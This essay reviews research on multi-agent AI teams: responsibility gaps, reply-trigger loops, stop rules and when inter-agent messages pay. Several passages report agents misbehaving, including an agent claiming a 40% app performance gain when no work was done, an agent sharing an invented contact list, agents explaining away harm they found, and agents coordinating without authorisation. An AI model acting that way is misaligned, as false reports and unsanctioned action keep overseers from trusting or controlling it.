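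In the clinic, it was usually clear who should act, because every caller had an agent. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Many of the patients the team missed got an appointment on a later day because the agents avoided displacing a routine appointment. Three instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. They told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from another caller, and to book before ending the call. These instructions mostly clarified what an agent should do, rather than which agent should do it.

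Agents in the clinic sometimes did worse when they could message each other. Opus 5's agents succeeded with 81.0% of patients without messaging and 69.5% with it. They shared patient notes and a calendar, so they could coordinate without messages. This is one of the few experiments in which the same agents did better without messaging, but it doesn't establish that messaging took time away from booking.

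The group orders failed for nearly the opposite reason. The agents knew who should act, but the one that placed the order often did so before the harness delivered another agent's message. One user might ask for only a side dish, for example, and that user's agent would pass the request on. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, that user's agent had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had entered the ordering agent's context in only 47% to 67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% succeeded without any change, 47.4% succeeded when only a lead could place the order, and 73.1% succeeded when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

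### When every agent is responsible

Teams can also overlook unassigned work because agents are unsure who is responsible for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs down, but it couldn't do both.

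The manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each programmer. Nobody had the job of checking whether the finished program missed sick patients. Mythos Preview agents tested the whole program in fewer team runs than single-agent runs, although any of the team's nine agents could have done so. The teams also discovered harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague or explained it away. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 research on bystanders in emergencies.

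Across the models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, labelled these behaviours in the transcripts and had to support each label with a quotation. It had information about how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

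Two of the remedies bear on the tie-breaking problem. In one, the researchers told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it observed. This did not reliably help, and it left open which of the eight agents should run the test. In the other, the manager made one programmer responsible for safety and allowed it to change any file. These teams' catch rate was 26 percentage points higher than that of ordinary teams, although the benefit varied by model.

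But the two versions also asked for different things. The named agent had to ensure that the finished system met the safety goal, while all eight agents were given a general responsibility for safety and told to fix any problem they observed. A cleaner experiment would give the same instruction to one agent in one version and to all eight in the other.

The programmers in the ordinary team couldn't message each other directly, so discussion doesn't explain the missing tests. With Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, adding a group chat narrowed the gap. Uncertainty about who should act can therefore stop a team from acting even when its members hardly talk, and conversation can help resolve it.

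### Plans that keep growing

Uncertainty about who should act explains waiting and duplicated claims better than it explains ever-growing plans. The agents behind the Global Data Mosaic each added something new to the plan, rather than competing for the same job or waiting for each other. They didn't need to know who would bury the time capsules to propose a launch across 24 time zones. An agent unsure of its role would more likely have asked what to do.

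A defender of the view could answer that adding to a plan is one of the few contributions an agent can make without taking a job from another agent. A group with no assigned work may therefore drift towards planning. This fits the Village election, where agents proposed several procedures while none of them published the ballot form. It may also fit Hall's constitution writers. A constitution settles who may decide what, so agents unsure of their authority had a reason to keep adding clauses.

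Uncertainty about who should act may encourage long plans in a group, but it isn't necessary for them. Cuadron and colleagues studied programming agents that worked alone, and these agents also extended plans without carrying them out, though a lone agent can't be in doubt about who should act.

Giving agents roles doesn't always remove uncertainty about who should act. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that role confusion was among the main failures in teams of three to 20 game-playing agents, even though the agents had different roles and abilities. In some other groups, prompts that imposed roles or a chief executive have had little effect. A role such as "coordinator" doesn't specify who should do a particular task, such as booking a room, and it gives its holder a reason to write more messages.

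In the code-merging results, an unguided lead lowered the team's score, while a stated order and a rule about what to drop usually raised it. This suggests that an owner would need similar guidance to stop a plan from growing. An agent in charge of the Mosaic could have kept expanding it just as the group did, unless somebody had told it what to leave out.

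## The view that message triggers and missing stop rules keep the talk going

Even when every job has an owner, agents may keep talking because of how their harness assigns turns. Many harnesses give an agent a turn whenever a message arrives, and some require it to reply. One agent's reply then triggers turns for the others, and their replies trigger more. If this is the cause, developers can fix it without retraining the models, by changing which messages trigger a turn or adding a stop rule.

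### The reply threshold

Suppose a group has *n* agents and every message triggers a turn for all the others. Each of the *n* − 1 recipients answers with probability *p*, whatever the others do. On average, one message then draws

*m* = *p*(*n* − 1)

replies. Each reply draws *m* replies of its own, so the first message leads to *m* replies, then *m*² replies to those, then *m*³, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the average number of messages in the whole exchange, including the first, is

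1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

If *m* is above 1, each round of replies is on average larger than the one before, and the sum has no limit.

If each of five agents replies to any message from another agent with probability *p* = 0.2, each message draws an average of *m* = 0.8 replies, and exchanges average five messages in total. If *p* is 0.3, *m* rises to 1.2, and the average total reaches about 32 messages after ten rounds of replies and 225 after 20.

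Some exchanges above the threshold still die out, because all four recipients may stay silent. Let *q* be the chance that an exchange eventually dies out. For that to happen, each recipient must either not answer (probability 0.7) or send an answer whose own exchange dies out (probability 0.3*q*), so *q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴. The solution below 1 is about 0.6, so about 40% of opening messages start an exchange that continues until something outside it intervenes. After five separate opening messages, the chance that at least one has started such an exchange is about 92%.

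The threshold is *p* = 1/(*n* − 1), which is 25% for five agents, 10% for 11 and about 4% for 27. Agents whose conversations end in a small group may therefore never stop talking in a large one. With two agents, *m* equals *p* and can't exceed 1, so an exchange lasts indefinitely only if both always answer. If they answer 95% of the time, it ends after 20 messages on average.

Agents can end an exchange by staying silent, but each silent turn still requires a model call. In the group with *p* = 0.2, an exchange averages five messages, which trigger 20 turns. Four of these turns produce a reply, and the other 16 are silent. A developer who blogs as suzuke found in March 2026 that a harness had been prompting an idle agent every 60 seconds to look for pending tasks. The agent answered "NO_REPLY" about 80% of the time, but the model had to process its instructions and tool definitions again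 each time.

Real agents are more likely to reply to a question than to a "noted", and a harness may deliver several messages together, so one reply answers them all. Agents may also run out of things to add, which lowers *p* and can end an exchange that began above the threshold. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular conversation will last, but it is more useful for explaining why one more agent, or a slightly chattier model, can make so much difference.

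### Why "please stop" is one more trigger

When a person asks all *n* agents to stop, and each agent replies with probability *p*, the request draws *pn* replies on average. With five agents and *p* = 0.3, that is 1.5 replies, each of which can start a new round. If the harness makes every agent answer every message, the request draws five replies such as "Understood, no more messages", which draw 20 more replies, followed by another 80.

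The request works only if the agents are able to stay silent and it makes them much less likely to reply. If it lowers *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, it leads to fewer than one further message on average.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that couldn't stop replying to messages. The agent, Ash, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and took part in a chat server with researchers and other agents. After one researcher pressed it to leave the server, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It answered again whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute the chat or stop processing messages. OpenClaw did let agents stay silent during periodic check-ins, where an agent with nothing to report replied with a fixed code that the harness hid from the chat.

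### An offsite that nobody had planned

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff began building HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely by AI agents, for his podcast *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists five agents: Kyle, who ran the company with Ratliff; Megan, head of sales and marketing; Ash, chief technology officer; Jennifer, head of human resources; and Tyler, a junior sales associate. They worked through Lindy.AI, a platform for AI employees, and could use email, phone and the workplace chat program Slack. Their main task was to build Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time online on the user's behalf and emails a summary of what it found.

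Ratliff had hoped the agents would largely build the company themselves. But they "just sit there unless you trigger them", he said in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). He set up calendar alerts and made incoming emails and Slack messages, including those from other agents, trigger turns.

Ratliff asked the agents on Slack how their weekend had been. They replied with invented hikes around the San Francisco Bay Area, and he joked that this sounded like a company offsite in the making. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025), which draws on Ratliff's article in *Wired*, reports that the agents posted 150 messages about the offsite in two hours. They polled each other on dates, discussed venues and compared the difficulty of hikes. Ratliff begged them to stop, but any incoming message triggered them to respond, so his pleas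 kept the discussion going.

The discussion used up $30 of credits, about 20 cents per message. Accounts differ on how it ended. Tangermann, in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, quotes Ratliff as saying the agents had "basically talked themselves to death", while Rock-Torcivia reports that Ratliff shut them down.

The talk displaced less work than its volume suggests. Without a message to trigger them, the agents would have done nothing during those two hours, so the main loss was whatever the $30 could have paid for later. The agents didn't always work when triggered, either. Ash once reported in detail that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, when no development had taken place. But when Ratliff gave them a highly structured environment, the agents produced a working prototype within three months.

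The agents behaved differently on the phone, where they could hang up. When Ratliff called Megan to suggest that it replace Kyle as chief executive, the agent often claimed to have another meeting and ended the call. These agents could therefore end a conversation when they had a way to do so, although an awkward call with the boss differs from friendly chat among colleagues. Ratliff often switched models, so the case can't be used to judge how any particular one behaves. By February 2026 he mostly used recent versions of Claude.

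### Endless goodbyes in 2023

Endless exchanges appeared in some of the first experiments that connected chat models to each other. In CAMEL, a 2023 research project, Guohao Li and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo play a user who gives instructions and another play an assistant who carries them out. The assistant sometimes gave a reply such as "I will do that" and then did nothing. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, even when the models wrote that they were stuck in a loop. The researchers limited the number of messages and also ended a conversation when the simulated user wrote an agreed phrase to mark the task as complete.

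Developers had similar trouble with AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents that Microsoft released later that year. Its documentation warned of a "gratitude loop", in which agents that had finished a task kept congratulating and thanking each other. It attributed the problem to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended not to follow the instruction to write "TERMINATE" at the end, and said that GPT-4 did not have this problem.

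If the stronger model stopped in the same framework, the harness can't fully explain the talk. The harness determines how many agents a message reaches and whether they may stay silent. The model's training and instructions influence how often agents answer when they have the choice. Changing the prompt also stopped the late-night congratulations between Anthropic's two shop agents.

### A loop that lasted nine days

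Shapira and colleagues deliberately started a loop in early 2026, after an earlier exchange had only looked like one. In that exchange, Ash and another agent, Flux, appeared to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took Flux offline. It later emerged that the exchange had depended on a user who stepped in every few messages and prompted the agents to write more.

The agents Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI. In one test, a researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and discuss recent projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

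In another test, the researcher told both agents to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a recurring job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

The same two agents ended one conversation within minutes and continued the other for more than a week. The most obvious difference is the instruction to keep replying, which pushed *p* close to 1, as it must be for two agents to continue indefinitely. The test therefore shows that such a loop can sustain itself, but not that agents often start one unprompted. The agents used only about 60,000 tokens in nine days, or roughly 280 an hour, so the loop can't have crowded out much other work.

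Agents without stop rules can also act endlessly. When a researcher asked Ash to keep updating a timestamp in a file and check whether it had gone stale, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. It correctly explained how wasteful ten such monitors would be, but left the first one running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

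### How common unbounded loops are

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. In the latest version, repeated steps make up 15.7% of the failures, not recognising that the task is complete 12.4%, and ending too early 6.2%. Most of the runs used models from the GPT-4 series or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rest used older or smaller ones. OpenAI's o1 assigned most of the labels, and its labels were 94% accurate in a comparison with human experts.

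These figures don't measure how much talk a stop rule would prevent, because a repeated step can be a tool call and repetition can be part of useful work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same scheme to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, 71% of the successful runs contained repeated steps, compared with 59% of the failed ones. A rule that stopped every agent at its first repetition would have cut short most of the successful runs.

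One repair that Cemri and colleagues tried made a conversation harder to end. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* describes a July 2026 scan that looked directly for missing stop rules in the code of 6,549 public agent projects. The scan used a tool that traces how one model query can lead to another and checks whether any limit covers the whole path. The tool reported 74 unbounded loops. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those scanned.

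| Type of unbounded loop | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a fixed workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

AutoGen projects contained 22 of the 68 loops. Only about a fifth of the loops were chats between agents, so most of the risk came from software that keeps retrying something.

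The true number of loops is higher, since the tool missed at least seven that other methods found. It also couldn't detect a group that has a limit but makes no progress before reaching it. Many of the projects may have had just one agent. If so, the share among groups that chat would be larger. But the scan found loops that could run away, which doesn't show that any did. With so few confirmed cases, a complete lack of limits is unlikely to explain most of the unproductive talk in 2026. Limits that are too loose, or that cover the wrong part of the program, are a more plausible cause.

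The scan also found a virtual assistant, published by the chip company NVIDIA, whose harness doesn't let the model stay silent. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the harness adds the message "Respond with a real output." and queries it again, with no limit on attempts. This assistant wasn't part of a chatting group, but the same check in a group would prevent any agent from staying silent.

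### How stop rules fail

A developer can end an exchange by limiting turns, time or money, or by having an agent or the harness judge when the work is done. A fixed limit is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it applies whether or not the task is finished. Anthropic recommends three rules for groups of agents that react to each other's findings: set a time budget, stop after a set number of rounds without new findings, and designate an agent to decide when the group has a sufficient answer.

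| Stop rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | Work may be unfinished when the agents reach it, or each new request may reset the count. |
| Time limit | A two-hour limit would have allowed the whole offsite discussion. |
| Budget | Talk can use up the money before the work begins. |
| Completion phrase | An agent may forget to write it, or write it too early. |
| No new findings | Each new date or hiking trail can count as a finding. |
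| Designated agent | It may declare the work finished too soon, or never. |

Budgets are especially weak against slow loops. At the rate Ash and Flux used tokens, a budget of one million, which a real project could easily need, would have lasted about 150 days. A limit on messages in that conversation would have caught the loop much sooner.

A limit also has to cover the whole loop. Suppose a harness allows an agent ten turns per request, and a second agent reviews the result and sends a new request whenever it finds a fault. Each agent stays within its limit, but the pair may never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes a similar case in an open-source project, where a command ends an inner loop while the outer loop keeps querying the model. The outer loop ends only when the model stops asking to use its tools, so stopping depends on the same model behaviour that the stop is supposed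 to limit.

Ratliff later told his agents to comment only once or twice in each conversation. If all five obeyed, they would send at most ten messages about an offsite instead of 150. But a prompt relies on the agents to keep count, and a new joke could start a new conversation, where the count would restart. A harness could enforce the limit by giving an agent no more turns in a thread after its second message. That would also silence an agent that had just found something important, so the harness would need an exception for urgent messages, which the agents could then overuse.

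Anthropic advises pairing a limit on repeated attempts with a fallback for when the limit is reached, such as passing the problem to a human or returning the best result so far with a warning. Without a fallback, the group stops wherever it is in the task.

### Ending the talk without starting the work

A rule that ended the offsite discussion after ten messages would have saved Ratliff most of his $30, but it wouldn't have advanced the app, because the agents stopped acting when the messages stopped. According to Rock-Torcivia, Ratliff found that they generally couldn't keep working unless a human kept prompting them. Their harness let conversation start automatically, but nearly everything else needed a person to start it.

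The natural response is to add triggers that don't depend on messages, as OpenClaw does. By default, it gives each agent a turn every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which the agent can edit to add its own next steps. An agent setting up an email account could list the steps and complete a few at each check-in. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents very rarely did this. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions. Faulty timers may have contributed, but after the researchers repaired the timers, the agents still didn't use the check-ins this way unless a human explicitly told them to. In the AI Village, too, an idle agent sometimes needed several automatic nudges before it went back to work.

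This view also fits the Village poorly, because the harness there keeps giving agents turns whether or not anyone has written to them, and they can choose a tool call each time. Some agents spent debate week building bug trackers, and o3 spent a week searching for a spreadsheet. They didn't need messages to keep going, so message triggers can't explain why they chose this work over the assigned goal.

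Forced turns help explain why agents with nothing to do still talk, as in Gemini 2.5 Pro's "I am waiting" posts and the idle coding agent's cheering. If their harnesses had let these agents sleep until they had work, the messages would probably have disappeared, but this would mainly have saved tokens.

Stopping the talk therefore gets more work finished only if the harness puts the saved turns to use. In the quiz-night example, it could close the discussion of sponsors after ten messages and give the next turn to the agent responsible for the room, with a prompt to book it. If it only closed the discussion, the quiz would still have no room.

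## Whether discussion pays for what it costs

Agents that can't talk may waste even more than those that can, though all four explanations treat the talk as waste. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They started programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a shared forum as a possible remedy but gives no results for one.

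A plan can keep two agents from editing the same file, and a report lets one agent build on another's result instead of repeating the work. A group that uses half its turns for messages may therefore achieve more than one that sends few.

### A model of what coordination costs

The Universal Scalability Law describes how much faster a job gets done as more workers join. Neil Gunther developed it for computers in 1993, and others have since applied it to robots, as in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025). For *n* agents, it gives

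speedup = *n* / (1 + *a*(*n* − 1) + *bn*(*n* − 1)).

The number *a* measures waiting, for instance when several agents need the only test machine. The number *b* measures the effort of keeping every pair of agents up to date with each other. Each of the *n* agents has *n* − 1 others to keep up with, so this effort grows roughly with the square of the group's size, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) explains. If *b* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and *a* is the share of the work that the agents can't divide.

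In a computer, *b* comes from keeping several copies of the same data consistent, according to *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008). Agents have a similar problem because each has its own notes and often its own copy of the files. The table shows the speedup for *a* = 0.05 and three values of *b*.

| Agents | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.005 | *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
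| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

With *b* = 0.01, a group of 20 agents is slower than a group of five. The fastest group size is the square root of (1 − *a*)/*b*, which here is just under ten. Beyond that, each new agent slows the group down, a decline that *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) calls "retrograde".

Agent groups show signs of the same pattern. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, and those running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. According to a formula they fitted to smaller teams, going from three agents to six multiplies the total turns by about 2.9. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. None of these figures measures *b* directly, and the best size will differ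 by task and model.

A group can't bring *b* down to zero by stopping discussion. Its agents would still have to find and repair conflicts that a message could have prevented, and those repairs are also part of the work of staying coordinated. A message is worth sending if it saves more work than it adds.

Suppose one of the four quiz-night agents uses a turn to announce that it has booked the room. Each of the other three uses a tenth of a turn's worth of tokens to read this, so the message takes 1.3 turns in total. If there is a 30% chance that another agent would otherwise have spent six turns booking a second room, the message saves 1.8 turns on average. In a group of 20, the same announcement takes 2.9 turns. It would then save more turns than it takes only if a duplicate booking were more likely or wasted more turns, which is quite possible with so many agents.

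The law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but a good message can reduce it. If one agent discovers that the venue provides a quizmaster and tells the others, they no longer need to find one. The formula can represent a speedup of more than *n* if *a* is negative, but it doesn't explain where the gain comes from.

### Silent teams, talking teams and single agents

Kim and colleagues included teams whose members never exchanged messages. Comparing these with the teams that talked isolates the effect of discussion from that of having several agents. The table gives rounded success rates for five of their six sets of tasks.

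| Task | Single agent | Silent team | Team with a lead | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Minecraft crafting | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The talking teams beat the silent ones on all five sets of tasks. But they clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, and they did far worse than one on crafting. So in most of these cases, messages helped a team, but using a team instead of a single agent helped little or not at all. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, even the messages didn't help. A silent team did about as well as a single agent (35% against 34%), while a team with a lead reached only 28%.

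The table probably overstates the benefit of discussion somewhat. The software joined the silent agents' answers without comparing them, so nobody caught contradictions. In the teams that talked, a lead or the other agents could check each answer. Some of the gap may come from this checking, which a program could arrange without discussion.

Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but individual results ranged from 70% worse to 81% better. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks alone, since there was less left to gain. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may exceed 45% on many of the same tasks.

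Kim and colleagues also report that success levelled off once teams sent about 0.39 messages per turn. This is weak evidence for a general limit because it comes from only three team designs in which agents exchanged messages. Teams using one of these designs, which combined a lead with messages between peers, sent 0.24 messages per turn and succeeded 45% of the time, almost as often as teams using the other two.

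### Extra messages in coding teams

The clearest evidence against extra talk comes from *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026). The paper uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, agents receive a finished program that they can run but whose code they can't read. They have to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests determine the score.

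Each team had a lead that assigned subtasks to other agents, called workers. By default, the agents communicated only when the lead assigned a subtask and when the harness returned the worker's result. In a second version, every agent could also message any other running agent. The teams used three sizes of GPT-5.6: Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest).

| Lead and workers | Messages from workers to lead, per task | Workers' questions answered | Workers' messages rejected by the harness | Change in score (out of 100) |
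|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 14.2 | 74% | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Terra | 11.7 | 28% | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Sol and Luna | 12.4 | 16% | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Luna | 12.8 | 20% | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna and Luna | 10.4 | 9% | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

These teams had detailed instructions to plan, build and then check the program. With minimal instructions, the all-Luna team lost 4.4 points. A loss of 7.1 points is severe, because without the message tool that team had scored only about three points more than a single Luna agent. Adding the tool therefore made the team score lower than one agent working alone.

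Most of the messages gave the lead information it would soon have received anyway. With minimal instructions, a Sol worker's typical message came 82% of the way through its subtask, shortly before the harness delivered the full result. Workers rarely wrote to each other, even when Samway and colleagues told them to treat the other agents as collaborators.

Luna's losses may also come partly from trouble with the tool. About half of the Luna workers' messages failed, typically because they used the wrong name for a setting or addressed an agent that didn't exist. This can't be the whole explanation, since Luna workers had just as many failures under a Sol lead, but that team lost much less.

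Even useful exchanges made no measurable difference to the strongest team. Sol workers often overwrote the program they were supposed to copy and asked where to find the original, and the lead usually told them within seconds. The workers might have found it without help, or the time saved may have been too small to affect the score.

The experiment tests only the effect of additional messages in teams that already had a good channel. In another part of the same study, some communication was well worthwhile. When the lead used Sol workers only for investigation and wrote the code itself, the team scored 63.6, against 57.7 for a single agent. A team that used workers at every stage scored about the same (63.2) and cost twice as much.

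This investigation, which Samway and colleagues call "planning", had little in common with the growing plans in the AI Village. In teams with Luna workers, each planner ran the original program about seven times and reported how it behaved. As the number of planners rose from two to 16, their reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters and the score rose by 2.2 points. The extra text was useful because it contained new facts about the program. The 16 tasks in another benchmark came with a file layout and tests, so there was less to discover, and workers that wrote code were usually more valuable than planners.

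The planning team cost $1.24 per task and the single agent cost $0.38. Samway and colleagues did not test the single agent on the same budget, for example by having it make three attempts and keep the best, so their study doesn't show whether the reports were the best use of the money.

In *CooperBench* (January 2026), messages between coding agents prevented some conflicts but didn't make the agents more successful. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit, but failed because they never discussed which values both pieces of code had to use. Other exchanges contained repetition, unanswered questions and false information. These models were older than Sol, which answered most of its workers' questions.

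### Pooling what each agent has found

Talk helped much more in an experiment where each agent held part of the evidence. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions but could try only eight inputs per function. Each was scored on its own predictions, with 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.5 for always predicting zero.

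All five agents had the same functions, though nobody told them so. Together they could collect up to 40 observations of each function, instead of the eight that one agent could collect alone. In one condition the agents worked alone, and in the other their instructions mentioned a message board but didn't ask them to use it. The limits on turns and tokens were the same in both conditions, and any messages counted toward them. The table shows average results for seven of the models.

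| Model | Messages per group | Score alone | Score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Only the first three models gained much. Argon gained three times as much as Astra with fewer messages, apparently because its agents began to coordinate earlier. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their queries, and they waited for its first results before trying complementary inputs. In the matching Astra run, the agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries, too late to divide up the search. Eichhorn and colleagues base this explanation on a few transcripts, but it fits the difference in scores.

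The Fable agents typically checked the board, found it empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. In versions with 16 or 32 queries per function, no other agent read any of the summaries posted when all functions were shared, so those summaries couldn't have helped.

Some agents also stopped talking when it didn't help them. When the functions were all different, a Sol agent compared its values with a colleague's, reported that they didn't match and posted nothing more. With 16 queries per function, groups of Sol agents that shared no functions posted about eight messages after first reading a colleague's post, while groups that shared all their functions posted about 32. This is evidence that Sol, at least in late 2026, didn't always answer whatever it received. With 32 queries per function, the benefits of talking largely disappeared, because agents could learn enough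 alone.

Needing more data wasn't enough to make discussion useful either. Sol and Astra gained little from it with only four queries per function, although they had the most to gain from pooling data. They often sent broad requests for advice, and rarely asked for particular data or noticed that their tasks were the same.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports even larger benefits on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Three agents that shared their evidence solved as much as 13 independent agents, and five solved as much as 33. The advantage appeared only after an initial period in which the overhead of coordination outweighed its benefits, so a shorter run could have led to the opposite conclusion. The games also give quick and reliable feedback, so an agent that shares a wrong idea can soon find out. An agent that shares an invented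 contact list, as o3 did in the AI Village, may mislead the others for hours.

Eichhorn and colleagues note that a large group of agents also used a shared message board before acting together effectively, though without authorisation, in July 2026.

### A shared forum in a search for security flaws

In Anthropic's search for software flaws, the 45 agents with a forum found far more flaws than the independent agents, but did about equally well per token within the core directories. Only the forum group could choose where to search, so Anthropic would have needed a third group with the same freedom but no forum to isolate the forum's value.

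Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. Running both methods would have been better than relying on either. The agents with a forum built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which probably helps explain the small overlap. They also reviewed each other's findings, which used tokens without finding more flaws. The review may have removed false alarms, but the number of tokens used per flaw doesn't measure that benefit.

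Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that discussion can fail to pool information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random choice.

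These groups either didn't mention the decisive facts or gave them too little weight. More messages repeating what everyone already knew would have made the wrong choice look better supported.

### What agents write when messages help

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) examined messages in a setting that requires close coordination. Teams of three agents explored a game world, gathered materials, built things and fought monsters. Some tasks required two or three agents to act in the same step, and others required one agent to start something and another to finish it within a few steps.

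On the hardest setting, teams running Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available reward for coordinated tasks with messages and 5.3% without them. Teams running Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% and 3.8%. Rewards for ordinary tasks changed less, falling from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini and rising from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma.

Each agent chose an action at every step and could attach a message to it, so messages used tokens but did not replace actions. The result shows that the messages were useful, but not that each would have been worth a turn.

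The table shows how often messages had each feature. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the first five features, and a message can have more than one. The last three come from counts of words and question marks on the hardest setting.

| Feature of the message | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out several steps in order | 50.6% | 20.0% |
| Asks a particular teammate to do something | 41.1% | 31.1% |
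| Names a joint target | 39.1% | 30.6% |
| Coordinates timing | 35.7% | 21.7% |
| Describes a teammate's condition or needs | 27.6% | 14.4% |
| Contains "please" or thanks | 14.0% | 20.9% |
| Acknowledges a message | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Asks a question | 1.6% | 1.7% |

In one message, Gemini named a tree that needed three agents, assigned each agent a side to stand on and told them to wait until everyone was ready. Each of these instructions affected what a teammate should do next. Gemma more often reported its own position or asked for help. Gemini also mentioned timing more often, which may help to explain its better coordination, but the two models differ in many other ways, including how well they plan.

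Neither model asked many questions. The game showed each agent its teammates' health and position, so the agents may have had less to ask about than they would in a coding project. Instructions alone can also fail if the sender is mistaken about what a teammate can do.

### Which messages pay

Nobody has yet removed one kind of message while keeping the others, so any classification of messages has to combine results from different tasks. In these studies, the messages that helped gave recipients new information while they could still act on it.

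| Kind of message | When it pays | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Another agent works on the same problem and can still use it. | The recipient has finished, never reads it or will receive it anyway. |
| Claim, assignment or timing | It arrives before the agents start, or they have to act together. | The division of work is already settled. |
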